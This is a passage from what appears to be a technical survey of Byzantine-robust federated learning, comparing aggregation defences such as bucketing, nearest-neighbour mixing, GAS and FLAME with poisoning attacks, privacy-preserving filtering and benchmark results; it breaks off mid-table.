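Bucketing is risky when many clients are malicious. If three of ten clients are malicious and the server averages random pairs, they land in three different pairs in two thirds of rounds. Three of the median's five inputs are then bad, and it fails. Karimireddy and colleagues account for this by limiting the bucket size s to δ_max/δ, where δ is the share of malicious clients and δ_max is the share that the underlying rule can tolerate. For the median, δ_max is just under 1/2, so with 30% malicious clients s has to be 1, which means no averaging.

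*Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which involves no randomness. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, itself included, and then applies the aggregation rule. If three of ten clients send vectors far from the rest, each honest update's seven nearest are the seven honest ones. Seven of the ten mixed vectors equal the honest mean, so the median returns it exactly. Mixing helps less against copying than pairing does. In the example with 25 clients, the +1s become 0.5 and the −1s become 0, so the median falls only from 1 to 0.5.

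If a rule has the coefficient κ, mixing guarantees a new coefficient of at most

κ′ = 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f)

The coefficients of Krum, the median and the geometric median stay above a fixed constant however few clients are malicious, whereas κ′ shrinks towards zero in proportion to f/n. The limit f/(n − 2f) shrinks at the same rate, so mixing is optimal up to a constant. That constant is large, however, so mixing improves Krum's guarantee only when fewer than about 10% of clients are malicious. With five malicious clients in a hundred, the guarantee improves from 6.15 to about 3.0, but with 20 it worsens from 7.77 to about 17.5.

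The experimental results are more favourable than the formula. The experiments split MNIST among 17 clients, four of them malicious, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. The table gives the lowest accuracy across five attacks, measured on the best model from training. Without malicious clients, the plain mean reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
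| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Every rule had its highest worst-case accuracy with mixing, but mixing did not always give the best result against a particular attack. For example, under small shifts, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. Even the best worst-case accuracy was about 20 percentage points below the accuracy of training without an attack.

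### Splitting the update into groups of coordinates

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a remedy that still drops whole updates but judges each one by many small parts. In its comparison on CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious, Multi-Krum, DnC and the geometric median, which are designed to use all the honest updates, let in far more malicious ones on non-IID data than on IID data. The coordinate-wise median and Bulyan, which use fewer updates, kept the malicious ones out but still lost accuracy because they also left out honest updates that differed from the rest.

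Their method, GAS, works as follows:

1. The server divides the coordinates at random into p groups.
2. It applies a robust rule, such as the median, to each group separately.
3. It measures how far each client's values in a group lie from the rule's output, and adds up these distances over all groups.
4. It drops the f clients with the highest totals and averages the complete updates of the others.

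The rule's output is only a reference, so the final average still includes n − f clients. Liu and colleagues tested 50 clients, ten of them malicious, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the small-shift attack.

| Underlying rule | Alone | With bucketing | With GAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 37.0% | 45.9% | 55.7% |
| Bulyan | 30.6% | 46.0% | 48.9% |
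| Coordinate-wise median | 28.8% | 47.1% | 46.6% |
| DnC | 61.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |

GAS barely improved DnC here, but on FEMNIST it raised DnC's accuracy under the Min-Max attack from 8.3% to 74.4%. The number of groups also matters. Multi-Krum with GAS reached 55.1% with 100 groups and 63.9% with 10,000, then fell to 57.7% when every coordinate was its own group.

Another test measured how dropping too many clients affects accuracy. The server did not know that 20% of clients were malicious, and dropped either 10% or 30% of all clients. With five of the six underlying rules, accuracy was lower after dropping 30% than after dropping 10%, even though dropping 10% always leaves some malicious clients in. With Multi-Krum, for example, accuracy was 50.5% after dropping 30% and 54.3% after dropping 10%. DnC was the exception, with 60.5% after dropping 30% and 56.9% after dropping 10%.

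Summing distances over groups makes it easier to hide an attack that adds a large number to a single coordinate, which the tests do not cover. In the 10,000-coordinate example with 100 groups, an honest update is about 0.1 from the honest mean in each group, so its distances sum to about 10. If the reference is close to the honest mean, the attacker's sum is roughly the number it added, so any number below about 10 passes. With a single distance over the whole update, the limit would be about 1.

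### When the densest group is off-centre

All these remedies assume that the honest mean lies near where updates are densest. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, found that this often fails on non-IID data. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 honest clients and plotted the updates from six random rounds. A dense group of honest updates lay to one side of the honest mean, and the rest were scattered on the other side. They call this gradient skew and also report it on other datasets.

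Their attack, STRIKE, hides malicious updates in the dense group. The attacker, who knows the honest updates, takes these steps:

1. It finds the direction from the honest mean to the honest coordinate-wise median, which usually points towards the dense group.
2. It selects the n − 2f honest updates that lie furthest in this direction.
3. It places the f malicious updates as far from the honest mean as possible, while keeping each within the selected group's diameter of every member.

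The selected group and the malicious updates together total n − f, the number of honest updates the server expects. With four honest 0s and three honest 1s, the attack selects the 0s, and the three malicious clients also send 0. The server then receives the ten numbers at the start of this section and drops all the honest 1s.

The table compares STRIKE with the most damaging of six earlier attacks on each rule.

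| Rule | CIFAR-10, earlier attacks | CIFAR-10, STRIKE | FEMNIST, earlier attacks | FEMNIST, STRIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 47.6% | 42.9% | 62.1% | 22.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49.2% | 48.3% | 58.4% | 55.2% |
| Geometric median | 53.6% | 52.9% | 66.2% | 39.4% |
| Centred clipping | 51.0% | 50.7% | 72.1% | 18.9% |
| DnC | 60.8% | 59.2% | 75.4% | 17.6% |

On CIFAR-10, STRIKE's gain over earlier attacks is mostly small. It is much larger on FEMNIST, where Liu and colleagues suggest the updates are more skewed. The comparison leaves out the plain mean, which might have done well because STRIKE keeps its updates close to honest ones.

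Nearest-neighbour mixing lowered accuracy under STRIKE on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Accuracy fell from 43.0% to 39.6% with the median, from 43.3% to 40.4% with the geometric median, and from 53.4% to 38.9% with DnC. A likely reason is that mixing pulls outlying honest updates towards the dense group. In the ten-number example, it turns each 1 into 3/7 and leaves the 0s unchanged.

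### Honest clients with rare data

A filter that removes outliers can harm particular groups of users. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) tested backdoors on rare inputs, such as pictures of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks. Attackers making up 0.5% to 1% of users could plant these backdoors, and the attacks worked despite norm clipping, Krum and Multi-Krum. Wang and colleagues found that attempts to filter out the attackers also removed honest users whose data were diverse enough. An attacker with rare, mislabelled images and an honest user with rare, correctly labelled ones both send updates that resemble few others.

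Average accuracy can hide most of this harm, as it did when FLAME removed mostly honest updates on Reddit posts. Suppose all ten clients in the number example are honest, but the server still drops the three 1s in every round. The model settles at 0 instead of the true mean of 0.3. The average loss rises from 0.105 to 0.15. The loss of the three excluded clients roughly doubles, from 0.245 to 0.5, while that of the other seven falls from 0.045 to 0. A test set with few examples from the excluded clients would show even less of the harm.

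Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, point out that removal can also leave the labels unbalanced among the clients that remain. Giving those clients equal weight does not correct the imbalance. Their method treats the weights as something to learn and minimises

Σ w_i F_i(θ)

over both the model θ and the weights w_i. The weights add up to one, none may exceed a cap t, and at most s of them may be non-zero. With t = 1/(n − f) and s = n − f, this reduces to ordinary removal with equal weights. Clients report their losses as well as their gradients, which takes two exchanges with the server per training step. Parsa and colleagues report the largest gains over other robust rules when data differ strongly and many clients are malicious.

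However, minimising over the weights favours clients whose loss is low. If the current model is 0 in the ten-number example, the clients with 0 have no loss and those with 1 have a loss of 0.5. With s = 7, the weights that minimise the loss exclude the three clients with 1, just as a distance filter would. The method may therefore balance the labels among clients that the model already fits, but it does little to protect a client with rare data. A malicious client can also report a falsely low loss to get a larger weight.

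### When the plain mean is better

The plain mean never removes anyone, which makes it a serious competitor when attackers are weak. Two results from the analysis of wrong labels by Peng and colleagues show how weak they have to be. With a malicious share δ whose gradients lie at most A from the honest mean, the plain mean is off by at most δA. If the honest gradients lie at most ξ from that mean, no rule can guarantee an error below ξδ/(1 − 2δ) against arbitrary attacks, for δ up to one third. The plain mean therefore has the better guarantee when

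A < ξ/(1 − 2δ)

When 10% of clients are poisoned, their gradients may lie up to 1.25 times as far out as the most unusual honest gradient, and when 30% are poisoned, up to 2.5 times as far. The comparison somewhat favours the mean, because a robust rule may do better than its worst case when the attacker can only change labels. But Peng and colleagues also prove that when honest clients' data differ enough, the mean's learning error is within a constant factor of the best possible for any share of poisoned clients.

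The ten-number example meets the condition in only one of its two cases. If three of the 0s are malicious, ξ is 4/7 and A is 3/7. The mean then has an error of 0.13, while a filter that drops the 1s has an error of 0.43. If the 1s are malicious, the honest clients all agree, so ξ is zero. The filter then has no error, while the mean is off by 0.3.

LFighter, a filter built specifically for wrong labels, also depends on clients having similar data. It clusters the gradients and discards the smaller, denser cluster. This works well when the data are similar, but Peng and colleagues found that its performance falls when they differ strongly.

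A server cannot assume that attackers will only change labels, but it can use clipping to limit A, the largest distance between a malicious update and the honest mean. If clipping limits every update to length M, the honest mean also has length at most M, so A is at most 2M. The f malicious clients can then move the plain mean at most 2Mf/n away from the honest mean. This bound holds for any attack, but it is useful only if honest updates are short enough for M to be small.

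### Noise and conflict among honest clients

When a harmful update doesn't come from an attacker, the server may want to keep the client and reduce only the harm. If the harm is random noise, whether removal helps depends on how noisy the client is. Suppose nine of ten clients send the true gradient plus independent noise with a variance of 1, and the tenth has a noise variance of v. The plain mean of all ten has an error variance of (9 + v)/100, while removing the tenth client gives 1/9. Removal therefore helps only if v is above about 2.11, or a standard deviation about 1.45 times that of the other clients.

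If v is 9, the plain mean has an error variance of 0.18, and removing the noisy client lowers it to 0.111. Damping that client's weight to a ninth of normal gives 0.110, which is barely better than removal.

Removal costs more if the noisy client also has unusual data. Suppose its true gradient lies at a distance b from the others' and the model should serve all ten clients. Removing it then adds an error of b/10 that points the same way in every round, so over T rounds removal pays only if

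v > 2.11 + T·b²

With b = 0.34, the threshold is 2.2 for a single round but 13.7 for 100 rounds, assuming the gradients stay about the same. A server risks little by removing a noisy client for one round, but it needs to be sure that the client's data add nothing before removing the client permanently.

In linear regression, random errors in the labels average out as a client uses more examples. By the formula of Toso and colleagues, a client with nine times the usual noise variance can compensate by using nine times as many examples. Random errors in the inputs cause a bias that more data does not remove. If the variance of these errors is a quarter of the true inputs' variance, the model that best fits the client's data has coefficients 20% too small. Labels that are wrong in a consistent way also cause a lasting bias.

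Clients can also reduce the harm themselves before they send anything. In *Local Gradient Regulation Stabilizes Federated Learning under Client Heterogeneity*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) have each client store the gradient from every small batch of its local training. The client then picks half of these gradients one at a time, each time choosing the one that keeps the running sum shortest. It multiplies the other half by a damping factor, usually 0.2, adds all the gradients together and rescales the sum to its length before damping.

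Luo and colleagues tested damping the second half of the gradients with ten clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01, which makes the clients' data differ sharply. Damping raised final accuracy by about 1 to 2 percentage points on four standard image datasets and by 0.4 to 1 point on images of lung and colon tissue. With plain FedAvg, accuracy on the tissue images rose from 52.1% to 53.0%. When they discarded the second half instead, training on CIFAR-10 was slower at the start and less stable. With a Dirichlet parameter of 1, damping made almost no difference.

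When two honest updates conflict, the server can use projection, which removes from each update only the part that opposes the other. If ⟨g_i, g_j⟩ is negative, it replaces g_i with

g_i − (⟨g_i, g_j⟩/‖g_j‖²) g_j

Suppose client A sends (4, 1) and client B sends (−1, 1). Their inner product is −3. The table shows the result of each response. As before, a positive inner product means that a small step lowers that client's loss.

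| Response | Aggregate | Inner product with A | Inner product with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (1.5, 1) | 7 | −0.5 |
| Remove B | (4, 1) | 17 | −3 |
| Lower B's weight to 0.2 | (3.17, 1) | 13.7 | −2.2 |
| Projection | (1.10, 1.84) | 6.3 | 0.7 |

Only projection lowers the loss of both clients. Removing B or lowering its weight speeds up A's progress but gives B a worse result than the plain mean does.

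Projection is dangerous if any client is malicious, because the amount it removes does not depend on the length of the conflicting update. A single client can send the honest mean reversed and shrunk to a thousandth of its length. Each honest update that conflicts with this vector loses its whole component along the honest mean, so almost nothing remains of the step the honest clients agree on. A filter that rejects long updates would miss the malicious one, and clipping would leave it unchanged.

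## Computing cost, privacy and proof that the filter was applied

A filter that works well may be too slow to run in every round. Most filters also need access to each client's update, which can expose private training data, and clients cannot check that the server applied the filter. Cryptography can help with privacy and verification, but every step of the filter's arithmetic then takes far more computation.

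### Running time

To check an update's length, or its cosine similarity with a reference, the server goes through the update's d coordinates once, so n updates take n·d steps. A filter that compares every pair of updates takes d·n(n − 1)/2 steps. The table assumes a model with 11 million parameters, about the size of the image classifier ResNet-18, and a server that handles 10 billion coordinates per second.

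| | 100 clients | 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of clients | 4,950 | about 50 million |
| Length or reference test | 1.1 × 10^9 steps, 0.1 seconds | 1.1 × 10^11 steps, 11 seconds |
| All pairwise distances | 5.4 × 10^10 steps, 5 seconds | 5.5 × 10^14 steps, 15 hours |

Computing pairwise distances also takes more memory, because the server has to hold all the updates at once, which take up 4.4 GB for 100 clients and 440 GB for 10,000. With a length limit fixed in advance, it can add each update to a running sum and discard it. The server only holds updates from clients in the current round, so the extra memory is trivial for ten hospitals but a serious problem when sampling thousands of phones.

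The *SoK* benchmark by Zhang and colleagues lists how the computation required by 17 defences grows. It grows in proportion to n·d for norm clipping, centred clipping and FLTrust, and to n²·d for Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and FLAME. For DnC, the benchmark gives the cube of the number of sampled coordinates, or 10^12 steps for 10,000 coordinates. This estimate is too high, because finding the top direction among 100 updates takes only about 100² × 10,000 = 10^8 steps.

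### Normalised averaging

Zuo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Federated Learning against Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity*, propose a rule about as cheap as a length test. In Fed-NGA, the server scales every update to length one and takes the weighted mean:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η Σ p_i g_i/‖g_i‖

The table shows the server's aggregation time and the model's accuracy on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with 20% of clients malicious and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.6. The last column shows accuracy when the malicious clients send the honest clients' mean gradient with its sign reversed.

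| Rule | Aggregation time, no attack | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, reversed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-NGA | 0.23 s | 57.0% | 45.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.33 s | 48.5% | 38.6% |
| Centred clipping | 2.5 s | 50.2% | 37.3% |
| Geometric median | 5.2 s | 55.7% | 42.9% |
| Krum | 50.9 s | 36.2% | 0.5% |

Timings depend heavily on software and hardware. The median took 22 seconds on CIFAR-10, even though the model was much smaller. An attack can also slow down rules that repeat a calculation. On CIFAR-10, centred clipping took 5.6 seconds without an attack and about 1,000 seconds when malicious clients reversed their updates.

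In the five-client example from the first section, Fed-NGA shrinks the malicious update (−30, −40) to (−0.6, −0.8). The aggregate is (0.40, 0.36), which points in almost exactly the same direction as the honest mean. But normalising also lengthens short updates. In the ten-client example, an honest update has a length of about 1.04, mostly noise, and contributes only 0.29 along the honest mean after scaling. The reversed mean sent by each malicious client grows from 0.3 to 1. The seven honest clients contribute 2.0 and the three malicious ones −3.0, so the model moves backwards. The plain mean would have kept 40% of the honest step.

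Zuo and colleagues prove that training can reach a point where the gradient is zero, but only under a condition that rules out this case. When honest clients compute full gradients and a share δ of clients is malicious, the condition requires every honest gradient to have a cosine above δ/(1 − δ) with the true gradient. With 30% malicious clients, the cosine must exceed 0.43, and noise makes the condition stricter. Their other theorem doesn't need this condition, but with the best choice of its free constant, it limits the final gradient to 35 times the sum of the bounds on noise and on differences between clients. Even with no malicious clients, the factor is 8.

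### Secure aggregation hides what a filter needs

*Lancelot* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier attacks, DLG and iDLG, that recovered private training examples from shared gradients. Secure aggregation protects clients by letting the server learn only the sum of their updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts.

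Suppose clients A, B and C hold the updates 4, 5 and −30. A and B share the mask 50, A and C share −8, and B and C share −60. In each pair, the client whose letter comes first adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

| Client | Update | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 + 50 − 8 = 46 |
| B | 5 | 5 − 50 − 60 = −105 |
| C | −30 | −30 + 8 + 60 = 38 |

The messages add up to −21, the true sum, because every mask cancels. But the server cannot tell from the messages that C is the outlier, and B's message looks the most extreme. The server also cannot simply drop a message, because the matching masks in the other messages would then remain in the sum. Real systems draw the masks from a range so large that each message looks random.

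Several designs let a server filter client updates that it cannot read. They differ in what information they still reveal and whom clients must trust.

| Design | What becomes known besides the aggregate | What clients must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of length | Which clients failed the check | The cryptography |
| Two servers | Which clients the servers kept | That the two servers do not share data |
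| Homomorphic encryption with a key centre | The centre learns all distances and which clients it selected | That the centre and the server do not collude |
| Filtering by group | The sum of each group | The cryptography |
| Trusted hardware | Nothing, if the hardware holds | The chip and its maker |

### Proofs of length

*RoFL* (2021) adds a length check to secure aggregation. Each client sends a commitment, which hides its update but prevents the client from changing it later, and a zero-knowledge proof. Without revealing anything else about the update, the proof convinces the server that it meets a limit on its length. RoFL uses Bulletproofs, whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of values checked.

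RoFL gives the same protection as any length limit. It stops an attacker from replacing the whole model through a single client, but does little against backdoors that exploit the model's ability to memorise rare inputs. The mean of the honest clients' gradients with its sign reversed also passes the check.

Clients do most of the extra computation. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) estimate the time needed for a related proof, which shows that a client has correctly scaled its vector to length one. With a million parameters, the client needs about 156 seconds on a large cloud machine, and checking the proofs of 100 clients takes 168 seconds. If the time grows in proportion to model size, a client would need almost half an hour per round for a model with 11 million parameters, and a phone would need much longer. RoFL's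 proofs differ in detail, so they may take less time. RiseFL also checks limits on each update with zero-knowledge proofs, while EIFFeL relies on secret sharing, in which a client splits its update into random-looking pieces.

### Distances between hidden updates

Secret sharing can also be used to compute distances. Each client splits every parameter into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends one to each of two servers. Neither server learns anything from its share alone. Each server can add hidden numbers using only its own shares, but the servers must exchange data to multiply them, and computing one distance takes a multiplication for every coordinate.

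This exchange accounts for most of the cost. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for private versions of four filters on ResNet-18 with 32 clients, and for the same filters in its own framework, ABBR. The table shows totals for one round, including both the preparatory and main phases.

| Filter | Time, earlier method | Time, ABBR | Traffic, earlier method | Traffic, ABBR |
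|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 14,845 s | 132 s | 16,141 GB | 3.7 GB |
| FLAME | 14,840 s | 133 s | 17,217 GB | 3.7 GB |
| FoolsGold | 14,840 s | 133 s | 17,217 GB | 4.1 GB |
| FABA | 29,304 s | 150 s | 33,416 GB | 7.0 GB |

At the speed assumed earlier, computing the same distances in plain form would take about half a second. ABBR works as follows:

1. The two servers generate the same random matrix of +1s and −1s from a shared seed.
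2. Each server multiplies its shares by this matrix, which shortens every model from 11 million numbers to 2,332. This step needs only additions and subtractions, so the servers exchange nothing.
3. They compute distances between the short vectors under secret sharing and apply the filter.
4. They shorten any remaining update that is longer than the median length to the length of the shortest update, then average the full-size models.

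Random projection to 2,332 dimensions typically changes a squared distance by about 3%. The projection takes each server about 8 × 10^11 additions, roughly 150 times as many steps as computing the plain distances, but it reduces traffic, which was the bottleneck. With 128 clients, private FLAME took 961 seconds and 78 GB per round with ABBR, while the earlier method did not finish within 30,000 seconds.

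Without an attack, the projected filters usually lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points compared with the originals. The exception was FLAME on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 77.9% to 75.4%, or to 76.9% with about twice as many dimensions. These tests ran without the cryptography, to save time. Under a constrain-and-scale backdoor on CIFAR-10, ABBR cut the attack's success rate against FoolsGold from 92% to 2.7%. The shortening step stopped the attack, while the filter still accepted every malicious update.

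ABBR assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that both servers follow the protocol. If the servers pooled their shares, they could read every model. By default, they also see the factor by which the last step shortens each update, which reveals the relative lengths of the shortened updates but not their actual lengths.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues also describe BREA, which needs only one server because clients share pieces of their updates with one another and compute the distances themselves. However, this puts the heavy computation on the clients.

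Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Comparing and sorting encrypted numbers is especially slow, and Krum needs to sort distances. In Lancelot, a trusted key centre does the sorting. The server computes encrypted distances and sends them to the centre, which decrypts and sorts them and returns an encrypted list of ones and zeros marking the selected clients. The server multiplies the models by this list and adds them up without learning which ones it kept. The centre then decrypts the result for the clients.

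Jiang and colleagues timed Lancelot on graphics processors against plain computation and a standard encryption library, OpenFHE.

| Rule, clients, model | Plain | OpenFHE | Lancelot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, 10, LeNet-5 (62,000 parameters) | 1.2 s | 58 s | 3.7 s |
| Krum, 10, ResNet-34 (21 million) | 30 s | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes |
| Multi-Krum, 50, ResNet-34 | 41 s | 3.9 days | 3.9 hours |

Going from 10 to 50 clients raises the number of client pairs 27-fold, from 45 to 1,225, and Lancelot's running time rose 26-fold. A speed-up of about 20 times therefore helps when a few hospitals take part but does not make large rounds practical.

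The centre sees all the pairwise distances, so it can tell which clients resemble each other and which stand apart, although Jiang and colleagues describe the scheme as leaking no information. Krum outputs a single client's model, so even a perfectly encrypted version reveals that model to everyone in each round, though not whose it is. Multi-Krum avoids this by averaging several models.

### Filtering by group

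A server can also apply ordinary secure aggregation to small groups of clients, then filter the groups based on their sums, as in bucketing. This adds almost no computation, but the filtering is less precise because it acts on whole groups.

Suppose 5 of 100 clients are malicious and the server forms ten random groups of ten. On average, 4.2 groups contain a malicious client, and a filter that removed exactly those groups would also discard about 37 of the 95 honest clients. In a third of rounds, the five malicious clients are in five different groups, and the median of the ten group averages fails. With 20 groups of five, at most a quarter of the groups can be bad, but each client's update is then hidden among only four others.

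Averaging also makes small shifts harder to detect. In a group of ten with one malicious member, the shift in the average is a tenth of the original, while the noise falls only by a factor of √10. The ratio of shift to noise is then about a third of what it is in a single update. If the server forms new groups in every round, it can combine the sums over time to estimate what individual clients usually send.

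### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read or change. Clients can check which program the enclave runs before they send it encrypted updates. The program decrypts the updates inside the enclave and can apply any filter at close to normal speed.

The owner still controls everything around the enclave. *DIST-FL* points out that the owner can bias the model by withholding clients' messages. The owner can also restart the enclave from an earlier saved state and compare the results of repeated runs, which can expose individual updates. In a CIFAR-10 test with a single enclave, an attacker excluded clients with a particular kind of image, and accuracy on that kind fell to 12.5%.

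DIST-FL spreads the work over several servers with enclaves, and more than half of the servers must be honest. They keep a shared record that nobody can rewrite, which prevents restarts from an old state. Before the leading server aggregates, the other servers send it any updates it is missing, and more than half of the servers must confirm. Under the same attack, accuracy on the excluded images was 84.0%.

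Training with DIST-FL on 50 cloud machines in three data centres took about 2,350 seconds to reach 84% accuracy, compared with 1,210 seconds for one enclave. A system based on multiparty computation, in which several servers compute jointly on hidden data, had reached only 39% after about 2,100 seconds. Multiparty computation was slightly faster than DIST-FL with a 0.9 MB model but took about four times as long with a 13.1 MB model. DIST-FL does not cover side-channel attacks, which infer an enclave's secrets from traces such as timing.

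### Proof that the server applied the filter

A dishonest server could skip the filter, drop clients it dislikes or publish a different model. Lesaignoux and colleagues designed a cosine filter that anyone can check. Each client scales its model to length one and publishes a commitment to every parameter and to the original length. The server then does the following:

1. It adds up the scaled models to form a reference.
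2. It keeps every client whose cosine with the reference reaches a public threshold.
3. It averages the kept models at their original lengths.
4. It publishes zero-knowledge proofs that the cosines, the decisions and the average are correct.

Comparing each client with one reference avoids pairwise comparisons, whose number grows quadratically with the number of clients. The design also avoids sorting, which makes Krum and the median computationally demanding to prove. Divisions and square roots are also hard to handle in a proof, so the proof uses a squared form of the cosine test. It checks that ⟨g, r⟩ is not negative and that ⟨g, r⟩² is at least T²‖g‖²‖r‖², where g is the client's model, r the reference and T the threshold. The proofs hide which clients the server removed, and how many, so an attacker cannot use them to learn how close its model came to the threshold.

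The tests used handwriting, tweets and artificial data, and covered six attacks with 10% to 40% of clients malicious. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points over the three datasets, against 1.8 for FLAegis, the unverifiable filter on which the method builds. The main drawback of making the filter verifiable is therefore the extra computation. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points with median aggregation and by 4.1 with Krum, even though Krum was given the number of malicious clients.

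The prototype generated and verified proofs within minutes, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. For larger settings, Lesaignoux and colleagues give estimates for a cloud server:

| Parameters | Clients | Generating the proof | Verifying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 s | 86 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s |

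In the prototype, the time for the main proofs grew in proportion to both the number of parameters and the number of clients, so the 147-second estimate looks low. Scaling up the verification time gives about 16 minutes per round for 100 clients and 11 million parameters. That may be acceptable for hospitals that train a model over several weeks.

A valid proof shows only that the server followed the published rule, which may be weak. The server restores each model's original length before averaging, so one very long model can dominate the average unless the rule also limits length. The method offers the mean cosine as an optional threshold, but this can remove up to half of the honest clients when nobody attacks.

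The proofs protect clients' models from outside auditors and from other clients, but not from the server, which receives every model in plain form. Lesaignoux and colleagues do not address that problem, but they expect some of their techniques to apply to it.

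## What comparative experiments show

Most published results on a defence come from the paper that proposed it, and the clients, data and attacks differ from paper to paper. FLTrust, for example, did much worse in the EnCAgg tests than in its designers' own. Testing many defences under the same conditions reduces this problem, but the results still depend on the chosen settings and on correct code.

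Dao and colleagues found errors in the public code of several backdoor attacks. Most of this code adds the trigger to an image after normalisation, which rescales the pixel values, whereas a real attacker has to change the original image. The code for the A3FL attack allows pixel values from −2 to 2 instead of the valid 0 to 1, and the attack became much weaker once Dao and colleagues corrected this. The code for the 3DFed attack miscalculates distances between clusters when it runs the defence DeepSight, so DeepSight catches fewer attackers than it should.

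Papers also differ in when malicious clients attack. In some, the attack is a scaled-up update sent in a single round. In others, one malicious client takes part every few rounds, or all of them take part continuously for many rounds. In their 2026 survey, Raj P V and colleagues still describe datasets, data splits, attacks and metrics as inconsistent across studies.

### Seventeen defences against fifteen attacks

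The *SoK* benchmark is the broadest of these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against eight model-poisoning and seven data-poisoning attacks. They used two datasets, two training algorithms, and both IID and non-IID data (Dirichlet parameter 0.5), for 2,040 combinations in total. All clients took part in every round. In the MNIST experiments 24 of 50 clients were malicious, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments 4 of 20 were.

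The table averages results over both algorithms and both kinds of data. The model-poisoning columns show accuracy (higher is better), and the data-poisoning columns show attack success rate (lower is better).

| Rule | Accuracy, model poisoning, MNIST | Accuracy, model poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, data poisoning, MNIST | Attack success, data poisoning, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
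| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Bucketing, then Krum | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |
| SignGuard | 74.2% | 65.6% | 33.6% | 37.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

FLTrust did best in three of the four columns, but it had a clean server dataset drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data, and almost half of the attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded against it. Krum and Multi-Krum kept attack success on CIFAR-10 to about the level of random guessing among ten classes, but they did worse than no defence under model poisoning on MNIST. Among the rules that need no server data, FLAME was the most consistent, ranking between second and fourth in every column.

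The high share of malicious clients explains much of the poor MNIST result. With 50 clients, Krum and Multi-Krum tolerate at most 23 malicious ones, and the benchmark had 24. Bulyan, which averaged 56.4% in the same test, tolerates only 11. FLAME was at its limit because its cluster must contain at least 26 of the 50 clients, exactly the number of honest ones. If even one honest update is an outlier, the cluster must include a malicious update or it cannot form. When Zhang and colleagues raised the malicious share on MNIST from 10% to 48%, accuracy fell by about 35% for Krum and 20% for FLAME, but only about 1% for FLTrust and DnC.

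Bucketing did worst for a similar reason. If the server averages 20 updates in random pairs, the four malicious clients fall into four different pairs in about 69% of rounds. Krum then receives ten inputs, four of them bad, but can tolerate only three. With this share of malicious clients, Karimireddy and colleagues' limit on group size rules out pairs for Krum. The benchmark's 41.1% is therefore weak evidence of how bucketing performs when attackers are few.

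The CIFAR-10 results probably overstate how well the defences work against small shifts. The formula that Zhang and colleagues use gives a shift of 1.43 standard deviations with 24 of 50 clients malicious, but only 0.16 with 4 of 20. Averaged over all defences, the attack cut accuracy on MNIST from 95.1% to 57.6%, but on CIFAR-10 only from 71.2% to 70.1%. Baruch and colleagues did far more damage on CIFAR-10 with about the same share of malicious clients by using a shift of one full standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack needs manual tuning.

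An average over attacks can also hide a complete failure, which matters because an attacker who knows the rule would choose the attack that defeats it. For example, a rule that kept 71% accuracy against seven attacks and dropped to 10% under the eighth would average about 63%, close to Multi-Krum's score on CIFAR-10.

Fixed settings also distort comparisons. Zhang and colleagues followed the original papers as closely as they could, but FoolsGold failed to run on CIFAR-10 with the settings from its paper, and some filters needed a lower learning rate on non-IID data. The rules also differ greatly in speed. On the small MNIST network, DnC took 735 times as long as the plain mean and FoolsGold took 1,634 times as long, compared with 15 to 53 times for most of the simpler statistical rules.

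### Unequal data and local training

Every defence in the benchmark did better against model poisoning on IID data than on non-IID data, but the size of the gap depended strongly on how clients trained. The next table splits CIFAR-10 accuracy under model poisoning by training algorithm. In FedOpt and FedAvg, clients train for several passes before they send an update.

| Rule | FedSGD, IID | FedSGD, non-IID | FedOpt, IID | FedOpt, non-IID |
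|---|---|---|---|---|
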